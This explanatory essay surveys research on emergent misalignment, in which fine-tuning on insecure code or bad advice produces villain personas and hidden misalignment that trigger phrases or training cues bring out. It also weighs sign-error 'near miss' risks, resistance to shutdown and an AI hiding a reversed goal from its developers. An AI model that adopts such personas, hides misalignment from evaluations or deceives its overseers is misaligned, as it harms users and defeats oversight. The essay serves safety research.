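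Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before anyone fine-tunes the model on bad data. Nadaf gave the original model the same text twice, once with an instruction that the speaker is reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker is careful, and compared the activations. The differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Removing the shared part throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%. However, removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault it was being trained on, and all the measurements come from one model.

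### The opposite of good conduct, or a stock villain?

A worrying interpretation of these results is that a model which represents good conduct well is already close to one that does the opposite. If so, a better understanding of human values would make a reversed model more dangerous, as it does in Tomasik's SignFlip case. The small changes and the steering experiments support the claim that the two are close, but they don't show that the resulting model minimises V.

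The fine-tuned models get worse in some ways but not others, whereas an agent that minimised V would presumably get worse in every way people care about. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could have very different rates of each kind. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code talked more about control and invading privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to harm the user. The toxic-persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not make its factual statements less accurate.

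The other interpretation is that the model adopts a stock villain from its training text. Wang and colleagues say the steered GPT-4o sounds like a "comically evil character", and some of their reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" before answering. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. One of the features made a model output "One world, one people, all worshipping me". A tyrant who wants worshippers could cause terrible suffering, but has no reason to maximize it.

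The villain persona is also inconsistent. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and counted how many incompatible positions each model took. Leading chat models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another version, whose training data matched facts about Adolf Hitler, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?"

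In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to play any character well. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave an extreme rating (0 or 5) 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers in the same role also became less stable. They think this damage may occur alongside a shift towards a darker character.

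Incoherence limits the harm, but how much depends on what the villain wants. Suppose an AI in the 1,000-unit world decides how to use each unit separately. It behaves well in most decisions, adding 1 to V each time, and acts as a villain in the rest. The 6% and 20% columns use Betley and colleagues' two rates only as illustrations, because giving a bad answer in a chat is not equivalent to using a unit for torment.

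| What the villain does with a unit | V if it decides 6% | V if it decides 20% | V if it decides everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it for itself, worth 0 | 940 | 800 | 0 |
| Keeps miserable subjects, worth −1 | 880 | 600 | −1,000 |
| Produces torment, worth −10 | 340 | −1,200 | −10,000 |

A villain that produces torment makes the world worse than extinction once it controls more than one decision in eleven, but a villain that only wants things for itself never does, however many decisions it controls. An inconsistent agent would also struggle to carry out a long plan, so the table probably overstates what it could do.

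People may not always notice when training has produced a misaligned model. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice chose the aligned description every time, although they gave many harmful answers. Anyone relying on these self-reports would have judged three of the six versions safe.

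The inconsistency may also come partly from how researchers build these models. Graham and colleagues note that the two least consistent ones lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, so the training had damaged more than their character. Mixing ordinary examples into the data, as commercial developers normally do, restored consistency in some other models, which had learned a political slant from economics questions. The stock villain better describes what the experiments have produced so far, but more varied training could produce a much more consistent malicious character.

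### What the model already knows

Yudkowsky left open whether an AI can safely know about fates worse than death if its goal doesn't include them. This is the central difficulty for a language model, because it learns about cruelty from pretraining text before anyone starts to shape its behaviour. Labellers can give death and torture the same "bad" label, but the model could already tell them apart.

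Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the evil direction in saved copies of OLMo-3, an open model, from different stages of training. They could already extract it after 0.22% of pretraining. A vector taken from one of the earliest copies still steered the finished assistant, even though later training had refined the direction a great deal. They write that "post-training only tunes its volume", and most of the reduction came when developers trained the model on comparisons between better and worse answers.

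A paperclip maximiser and a language model have the same knowledge of people's fears, but they differ in how easily training connects that knowledge to their goals. The paperclip maximiser would need a large and specific change. In a language model, a few thousand examples of bad code can apparently make the connection.

Removing the knowledge afterwards is hard. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights of a misaligned model, and none removed the tendency. In the clearest case, the tendency formed again in the part of the model that the edit had cleared.

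Developers could instead remove stories about villains from the pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether this would help. They found that fine-tuning models on the human-written documents that most strongly activated the harmful features did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Training on stories about villains therefore seems less dangerous than training on examples in which an assistant acts like one, though the experiment did not test a model trained without such stories. Removing them might also make a model worse at recognising when a user is asking for help with something cruel.

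### Choosing data and testing the result

If the model has to keep the knowledge, developers can still choose the training examples and the traits they reward. Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways of letting customers fine-tune a model without making it broadly misaligned. The first method in the table uses the same measure as the penalty that kept GPT-2's text natural.

| Defence | How it works | Main drawback |
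|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Keeps answers close to those of the original model | Makes it hard to learn tasks that require different behaviour |
| Preventive steering | Adds the evil direction during training, so the weights have less reason to move that way | Can stop reinforcement learning from working |
| Inoculation prompting | Tells the model during training that it is evil, so bad examples say less about its normal character | Protects a smaller model less well |
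| Random ordinary examples | Mixes good conduct into the data | Gives weaker protection and makes answers less coherent |
| Selected ordinary examples | Picks good answers that misaligned models find especially unlikely | Needs deliberately misaligned models to make the selection |

The last method gave the best results overall. The KL penalty is also fragile, since a little training without it can bring the misalignment back.

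Inoculation prompting fits poorly with separation because it ties the bad conduct to a short instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way behave well by default, but that the instruction "You are evil" easily brings out the misalignment, and "You write insecure code" does so to some degree. Dubiński and colleagues found that even an instruction opposite in meaning to the one used in training could bring it out if the form was similar. A line left in a prompt by accident can therefore trigger the bad conduct, much as a mistaken minus sign in a utility function reverses an AI's goal.

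Mixing in good data has a related weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. An instruction to format the answer like code raised the rate to 25%.

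Later training on 10,000 examples of good conduct did not remove this hidden misalignment either. Wang and colleagues mainly asked ordinary questions, so the quick recovery they achieved may be less complete than it looked.

A useful test must include cues from the training data. It must also sample each question several times, since Weckauff and colleagues found many more harmful responses in ten runs than in one. Internal features can give an earlier warning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the usual tests still found no misalignment.

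Correcting the model as it runs is a weaker safeguard. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty only reduced the rate to 21–24%.

### Spite, sadism and punitiveness

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* concentrates on traits that involve a desire to make others suffer, which was not among the eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues measured. A spiteful agent will harm others even when this leaves it worse off, a sadistic one values their suffering, and a punitive one wants wrongdoers to suffer. The Center's earlier experiments dealt mainly with suffering that results from conflict between agents. The Center now also studies motives for causing suffering outside conflict,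 and wants to understand how training produces them.

In this agenda, a persona is a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in the pretraining text. If training strengthens one trait, the others may follow. This could harm developers, but it could also help them instil traits that are hard to train directly. Directly training a model never to exploit flaws in its tasks, for example, would require tasks without flaws. Telling a model to be strictly aligned might backfire if training then rewarded its inevitable mistakes, because the model would learn to break its own rules.

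The Center would rather have a misaligned AI that is indifferent to people than one that is malicious, which is Yudkowsky's reason for separation applied to character instead of a formula. In its review of 2025, it mentions unpublished experiments on whether constant-sum games make models spiteful. In such a game the players' scores always add up to the same total. If the total is 100 and the other player's score is s, the model's reward is

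100 − s

In a zero-sum game, a model whose goal is to win and a model whose goal is to make the other player lose will make the same moves and earn the same rewards. Training cannot distinguish them, but outside the game only the second has a reason to hurt anyone. The minus sign comes from the game's rules, which count one player's loss as the other's gain, so it can cause harm without any programming error. It is still unknown whether models generalise this way, as the Center has not published the results.

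### How human-like safe motives have to be

The Center worries about traits that models copy from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, worry about the opposite, that training will produce strange motives unlike anything human. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to them in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

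He accepts that current methods may well produce alien motives, and that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals, pursued hard enough, would leave a world of almost no value. But he thinks developers need an AI that follows instructions safely, not one with goals of that kind. In his view, its most important motives are those that make it refuse to seize power, to resist shutdown or to go out of control in any other way.

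These motives concern the AI's own actions rather than future outcomes. An agent that refuses to lie will refuse to tell one lie now even if that leads it to tell five later. Similarly, an obedient AI would accept an order to shut down even though it could then obey no further orders. Its reasons for refusing dangerous actions could be quite unlike a person's, as long as it refused in the situations it actually met. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

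Carlsmith acknowledges that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money, and that those AIs will have a reason to look for gaps in their own rules. If an AI that must not lie has many routes to power, it can take one that doesn't involve lying, so he also wants developers to limit the AI's opportunities. Alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a new situation, and he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in AIs smarter than people. He hopes less advanced AIs can be safe enough to help with research on better methods.

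Motives that apply to actions have a clear advantage when it comes to near misses. If an error reversed an AI's refusal to be cruel, the AI might be cruel whenever it had the chance, but it would not necessarily try to make the whole future as cruel as possible, as an AI that maximised −V would. Emergent misalignment is still a problem for this argument. Carlsmith's case depends on mistakes staying limited to a few situations, but the insecure-code experiments show that one narrow fault in training can worsen a model's conduct in many.

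Making an AI's motives more human-like does not solve that problem. A model that thinks in human terms may better understand what its developers mean by honesty or harmlessness, which Carlsmith counts as a reason for hope. But it can also adopt spiteful or cruel characters. An alien motive is harder to predict, but if it has nothing to do with people, it is less likely to turn into a wish to hurt them.

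## Deciding whether the precaution is worth its cost

Many designs that protect people from a reversed goal also make a working AI less useful. Suppose that in the 1,000-unit world, a precaution changes the result of a sign error from 1,000 units of torment to 1,000 paperclips. If the error has probability p, the precaution adds 10,000p to expected V, so it is worthwhile if it loses less than that when nothing goes wrong. The farmland AI gave up 390 units of flourishing, so on this benefit alone it is worthwhile only if p is above almost 4%. The decoy that singled out a natural crystal gave up 9 units at a weight of 20, so p must be above about 1 in 1,100. Rereading the code sacrifices almost nothing. Whether a precaution is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured.

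### Two estimates from 2020

In 2020, the LessWrong user Anirandis asked how likely a bug was to cause a hyperexistential catastrophe, given that a sign error had already reversed GPT-2's training.

One commenter considered an AI trained from scratch on the negative of its intended objective, and put the chance that it kills everyone before anybody notices at under one in a million. The commenter had made this mistake many times, and each time the system had failed to learn anything, so the commenter thought that the most likely outcome. If the system did learn, people would see the problem and turn it off. The commenter would have given an even lower estimate but was cautious about very small probabilities.

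A more worried participant initially put the probability at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. These arguments lowered that estimate roughly tenfold, but 1 in 30,000 still seemed far too high for something so bad.

The lower of the two estimates assumes that the sign error has already happened, while the higher one includes the chance that it happens. If one project in a hundred made the error, the lower estimate would imply a chance of less than 1 in 100 million per project, over 3,000 times lower than the higher estimate. It also counts any outcome in which everyone dies, whether or not torment follows.

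The lower estimate of one in a million doesn't carry over to models that learn about the world before rewards shape their behaviour, as language models do. The same commenter accepted that a sign error could be dangerous if developers gave a written goal to an AI that already knew a great deal and took the goal literally, but seriously doubted that anyone would build AI this way. Language models have no written goal, but they already know a lot when training with rewards begins. GPT-2 could write fluent English before its reversed training started, which is why it learned the wrong thing instead of nothing.

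Another reply in the discussion argued that a sign error produces the worst outcome only if the AI also has an accurate description of human values and pursues its goal competently. GPT-2 met neither condition, and its output was nowhere near the worst possible. By this argument, a future model that wrote programs would write useless code if its reward were reversed.

### Would somebody notice?

The forum user Dach, in *All of Dach's Comments + Replies*, pointed out that an error like GPT-2's becomes obvious very early in training. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah lists whether progress will be gradual as one of the questions that divide people on AI risk, since gradual progress lets people correct AI systems.

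A reversed AI might try to hide the error until its release. Anirandis raised this with Shah and came to agree with him that it was plausible only if the system was already intelligent enough to think of it. An AI that learns everything under the reversed reward would misbehave long before it could deceive anyone. This early warning is less reliable if pretraining has already taught the AI how people deceive each other.

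Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, replied that many organisations have careful developers, automated tests and sanity checks, but that all of these sometimes fail, and disasters happen when they fail together. He mentioned a warehouse explosion that welders set off while trying to make the building safer. He also recalled that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, trained in about two hours, so on a larger cluster of computers a system with a reversed goal might learn a great deal while its only supervisor was out of the room.

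If three checks each miss a sign error one time in a hundred, and they fail independently, all three miss it one time in a million. But if everyone who wrote the checks used the same wrong sign convention, all three would miss the error together. If this joint failure happens one time in a thousand, the error gets through about a thousand times as often as it would with independent checks.

Errors can also enter after testing. Gwern, who gave the earlier example of a reversed database flag, said that configuration mistakes cause a large share of major failures at cloud providers. Anirandis eventually concluded that an obvious sign error was unlikely to survive until release, but remained worried about errors introduced later. Another participant thought training was still the more dangerous period, because that is when an AI learns most and first becomes capable of serious harm. Developers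 also leave training runs going overnight because computing time is so expensive.

### Can an AI's values be slightly wrong?

Dach doubted that most near misses could happen at all, writing, "You can't really be accidentally slightly wrong." Dach argued that human values are so intricate that only a method that keeps correcting its model of them could get close, and that such a method would also correct a small mistake, such as caring a little too much about shrimp. On this view, any other method would produce an AI with values far from human ones, and the likely result would be extinction. Dach thought literal sign errors were still possible, but could enter at only a few points that developers would guard with special care.

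The argument depends on each correction moving the AI in the right direction. Suppose an AI starts by valuing a unit of torment at −2, and each round of feedback closes half the gap to the true value of −10. Its estimate moves to −6, then −8, then −9. If a sign error reverses each update, the estimate instead moves to +2, then +8, then +17. Flourishing counts as +1, so the AI prefers torment after one reversed round. Anirandis raised this kind of fault in reply, noting that error-correcting memory can protect a stored function but a reversed update seems harder to prevent.

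The AI also has to keep accepting corrections. Dach described a sign error that makes an AI stop updating its model of human values and then maximise whatever the model contains. Dach expected the result to be nonsense, no worse than an AI that maximises paperclips. That seems right if the updates stop early, but if they stop late, the AI may understand people well and still have a slightly wrong idea of happiness, which is the MisconfiguredMinds case.

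Tomasik gives a more basic reason for doubt in his Reducing Suffering essay. Like the AI told to make people smile, an advanced AI might understand what people intended without caring about it, so learning the correct definition of happiness would give it no reason to drop a faulty one. Further training can also spread a narrow fault instead of correcting it, as emergent misalignment shows.

Dach argues more convincingly that the damage from a sign error depends on where it occurs. On a forum that sorts comments by score, reversing the order puts the worst comments at the top, but reversing the effect of an upvote puts comments with no votes there, which is merely odd. Similarly, an AI with a reversed bonus for trying new strategies might never try anything and so never become dangerous. Many sign errors would break an AI harmlessly in this way, so an estimate of p should count only errors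 that reverse what the AI values and leave its abilities intact.

### Does alignment research raise the risk?

In Tomasik's curve, near-miss risk rises and then falls as alignment research increases. He compares it to the Laffer curve, which relates tax revenue to the tax rate. He gives no figures, but a simple model shows what the curve implies.

Let a be the progress of alignment research, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the AI aims at human values with probability a and otherwise makes paperclips. If it does aim at human values, it has a 0.01(1 − a) chance of a complete sign error, because better research also removes errors. The overall chance of a near miss is then

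0.01 · a(1 − a)

which is highest at a = 0.5.

| Progress, a | Chance of a near miss | Expected V, torment at −10 per unit | Expected V, torment at −1,000 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09% | 90 | −801 |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 473 | −2,003 |
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 890 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If torment counts −10 per unit, more research always helps, even while the near-miss risk is rising, because success becomes more likely too. At −1,000, the first half of the research makes things worse, and expected V does not return to zero until a is about 0.9. Philosophers have compared a similar problem in AI safety to giving chalk to a climber who is certain to fall, because the chalk helps the climber get higher, which makes the fall worse.

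Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on a cosmic scale) acknowledges that small improvements in alignment could raise near-miss risk. Alignment could also give cruel people control of a powerful technology, and an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life without preventing serious suffering. But alignment research makes it less likely that an uncontrolled AI will run suffering programs or start destructive conflicts. Given these opposing effects, the guide says it is doubtful that such research reliably reduces s-risks.

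Tomasik himself thinks an AI that is indifferent to people might also cause a great deal of suffering, which can reverse the result in the last column. Suppose the paperclip maximiser uses just 10 of its 1,000 units for worker programs that are in torment. At −1,000 per unit, V without any alignment research becomes −10,000, and every step of research improves the expected result.

He also thinks a near-miss AI might have learned enough about human values to avoid causing the worst suffering. Suppose only one near miss in a hundred is a complete sign error and the rest produce miserable minds at −1 per unit. The average loss from a near miss then falls from 1,000,000 to about 11,000, which is close to the 10,000 used for the third column, where research always helps.

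### Tomasik's break-even calculation

Tomasik's rough calculation, in which concern for suffering does net harm if a sign error is more likely than one in a million, depends on three inputs. Let s be the amount of suffering in the future by default, as a share of the most that anyone could create. Let r be the share of it that the concern would prevent, and m the share of the maximum that a reversed AI would actually produce. For small probabilities, the concern reduces expected suffering if the chance of a sign error is below

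rs/m

Tomasik's figure comes from setting s to one in a million and, in effect, r and m to 1. The table changes one input at a time.

| Default suffering, s | Share prevented, r | Share a reversed AI produces, m | Break-even chance of a sign error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 100% | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
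| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |

At the worried participant's revised estimate of a 1 in 30,000 chance of error, including concern for suffering does net harm in the first two rows and net good in the last two. Nobody knows s or m to within a factor of a hundred, so the calculation can't settle whether to include it. It does show that a working decoy or switch, by bringing m close to zero, would let designers include concern for suffering even if sign errors were fairly common.

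### Is this Pascal's mugging?

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be God and threatens to torture an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over five dollars. However unlikely the claim is, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Most people conclude that something is wrong with letting a tiny chance of a vast harm decide what they do.

The commenter who gave the lower estimate thought that acting on it would be the same mistake as paying the mugger. The commenter chose one in a million out of discomfort with smaller numbers. Because hardly anyone could make a million such statements and be wrong only once, the commenter would give the mugger about the same odds, but still wouldn't pay.

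Another participant replied that they based their estimate on an error that had already happened at a major AI company, and that extra care in future might lower the probability only about tenfold. Someone else suggested that the mugger is a poor comparison, because people refuse to pay a mugger partly to discourage threats, and bugs can't be discouraged that way. The first commenter answered that they would also reject an argument based on heaven and hell, where nobody is exploiting them.

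The reply about evidence seems the better one. A known mechanism and a past case give designers something to investigate and fix, whereas a probability that is only the lowest point on somebody's scale is weak evidence about sign errors. The resources an AI can control also limit the possible loss, while a mugger can always claim a larger one. Small risks also add up. If each of 10,000 training runs had an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1%.

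### What the precaution takes from other work

The participants disagreed more about whether to campaign against sign errors than about whether to fix them. One thought another hour or so of reading the code could have prevented OpenAI's bug. The commenter with the lower estimate expected sign errors to happen again without much effect on the world. This commenter thought that warning machine-learning researchers about them would mainly make concern about AI look crazy, and would do more harm than good even if the risk were 1 in 30,000. A more worried participant conceded that the message needed to be subtle and respectable, and that ordinary alignment research was probably still more important, but thought sign errors were a vastly easier problem.

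The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide makes a similar case for work on extreme suffering in general. Few people work on it, so the best opportunities may still be open. Avoiding the worst outcomes may also require only roughly influencing an AI's preferences, not solving alignment completely. But the guide also gives reasons to expect such outcomes to be very improbable. There is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering.

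Dach argued that the catastrophe is unlikely partly because people will worry about it and take precautions. If so, a low estimate of its probability depends on those precautions, and developers can't use it as a reason to drop them.

### How much weight to give suffering

The value of −10 for a unit of torment combines a guess about how bad torment could be with a moral judgement about how much flourishing would outweigh it. The table shows how much flourishing a designer should be willing to give up for a precaution that turns 1,000 units of torment into paperclips.

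| Value of a unit of torment | Error chance 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| −10 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 3 |
| −1,000 | 1 | 33 | 333 |
| −100,000 | 100 | All 1,000 | All 1,000 |

In the last two cells, the expected harm of a V-maximiser without the precaution exceeds the 1,000 units of flourishing it could create, so a designer who accepted those figures should prefer not to build it. The rows differ at least as much as the forum estimates do, so two people can agree about the chance of a bug and still disagree about whether to take the precaution.

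Classical utilitarians count happiness and suffering equally, so they might use one of the upper rows unless torment could be far more intense than any happiness. The guide describes other views on which preventing severe suffering always comes first. People who hold these views would give up any amount of flourishing to prevent it, but they still have to compare one source of suffering with another. For example, the AI that counted only happiness tolerated 50 units of torment among its worker programs. A V-maximiser avoids those 50 units but produces 1,000 if its sign flips. If only suffering counts, V is the better goal unless the chance of a sign error is above about 5%.

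Views about future people also matter. In the AI Impacts interview, Shah says that people will care far less about AI safety if they reject longtermism, which gives great importance to the distant future, or the total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. These are not the disagreements he would stress himself. Another position, the Asymmetry, treats creating a miserable life as bad but creating a happy one as at best neutral. It supports precautions against torment without giving suffering priority among existing people.

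More recent arguments are meant not to depend on choosing one of these theories. The guide cites Gloor's 2022 idea of "minimal morality", which it describes as including a duty to avoid foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes for others, whatever else is valuable. It also considers people who are unsure which moral theory is right, who might favour preventing extreme suffering because nearly all theories agree that it is bad but disagree about what makes a future good.

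The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that moral uncertainty can also favour preventing extinction, because survivors would have time to work out what matters. The guide replies that typical human values also tend to have lost control in futures full of suffering, so those futures would remove the same opportunity. Both sides would welcome a precaution that prevents torment without making extinction more likely. They would disagree about any precaution that takes researchers away from preventing extinction, and about the floor at extinction, which makes even a working AI accept a gamble between flourishing and torment.
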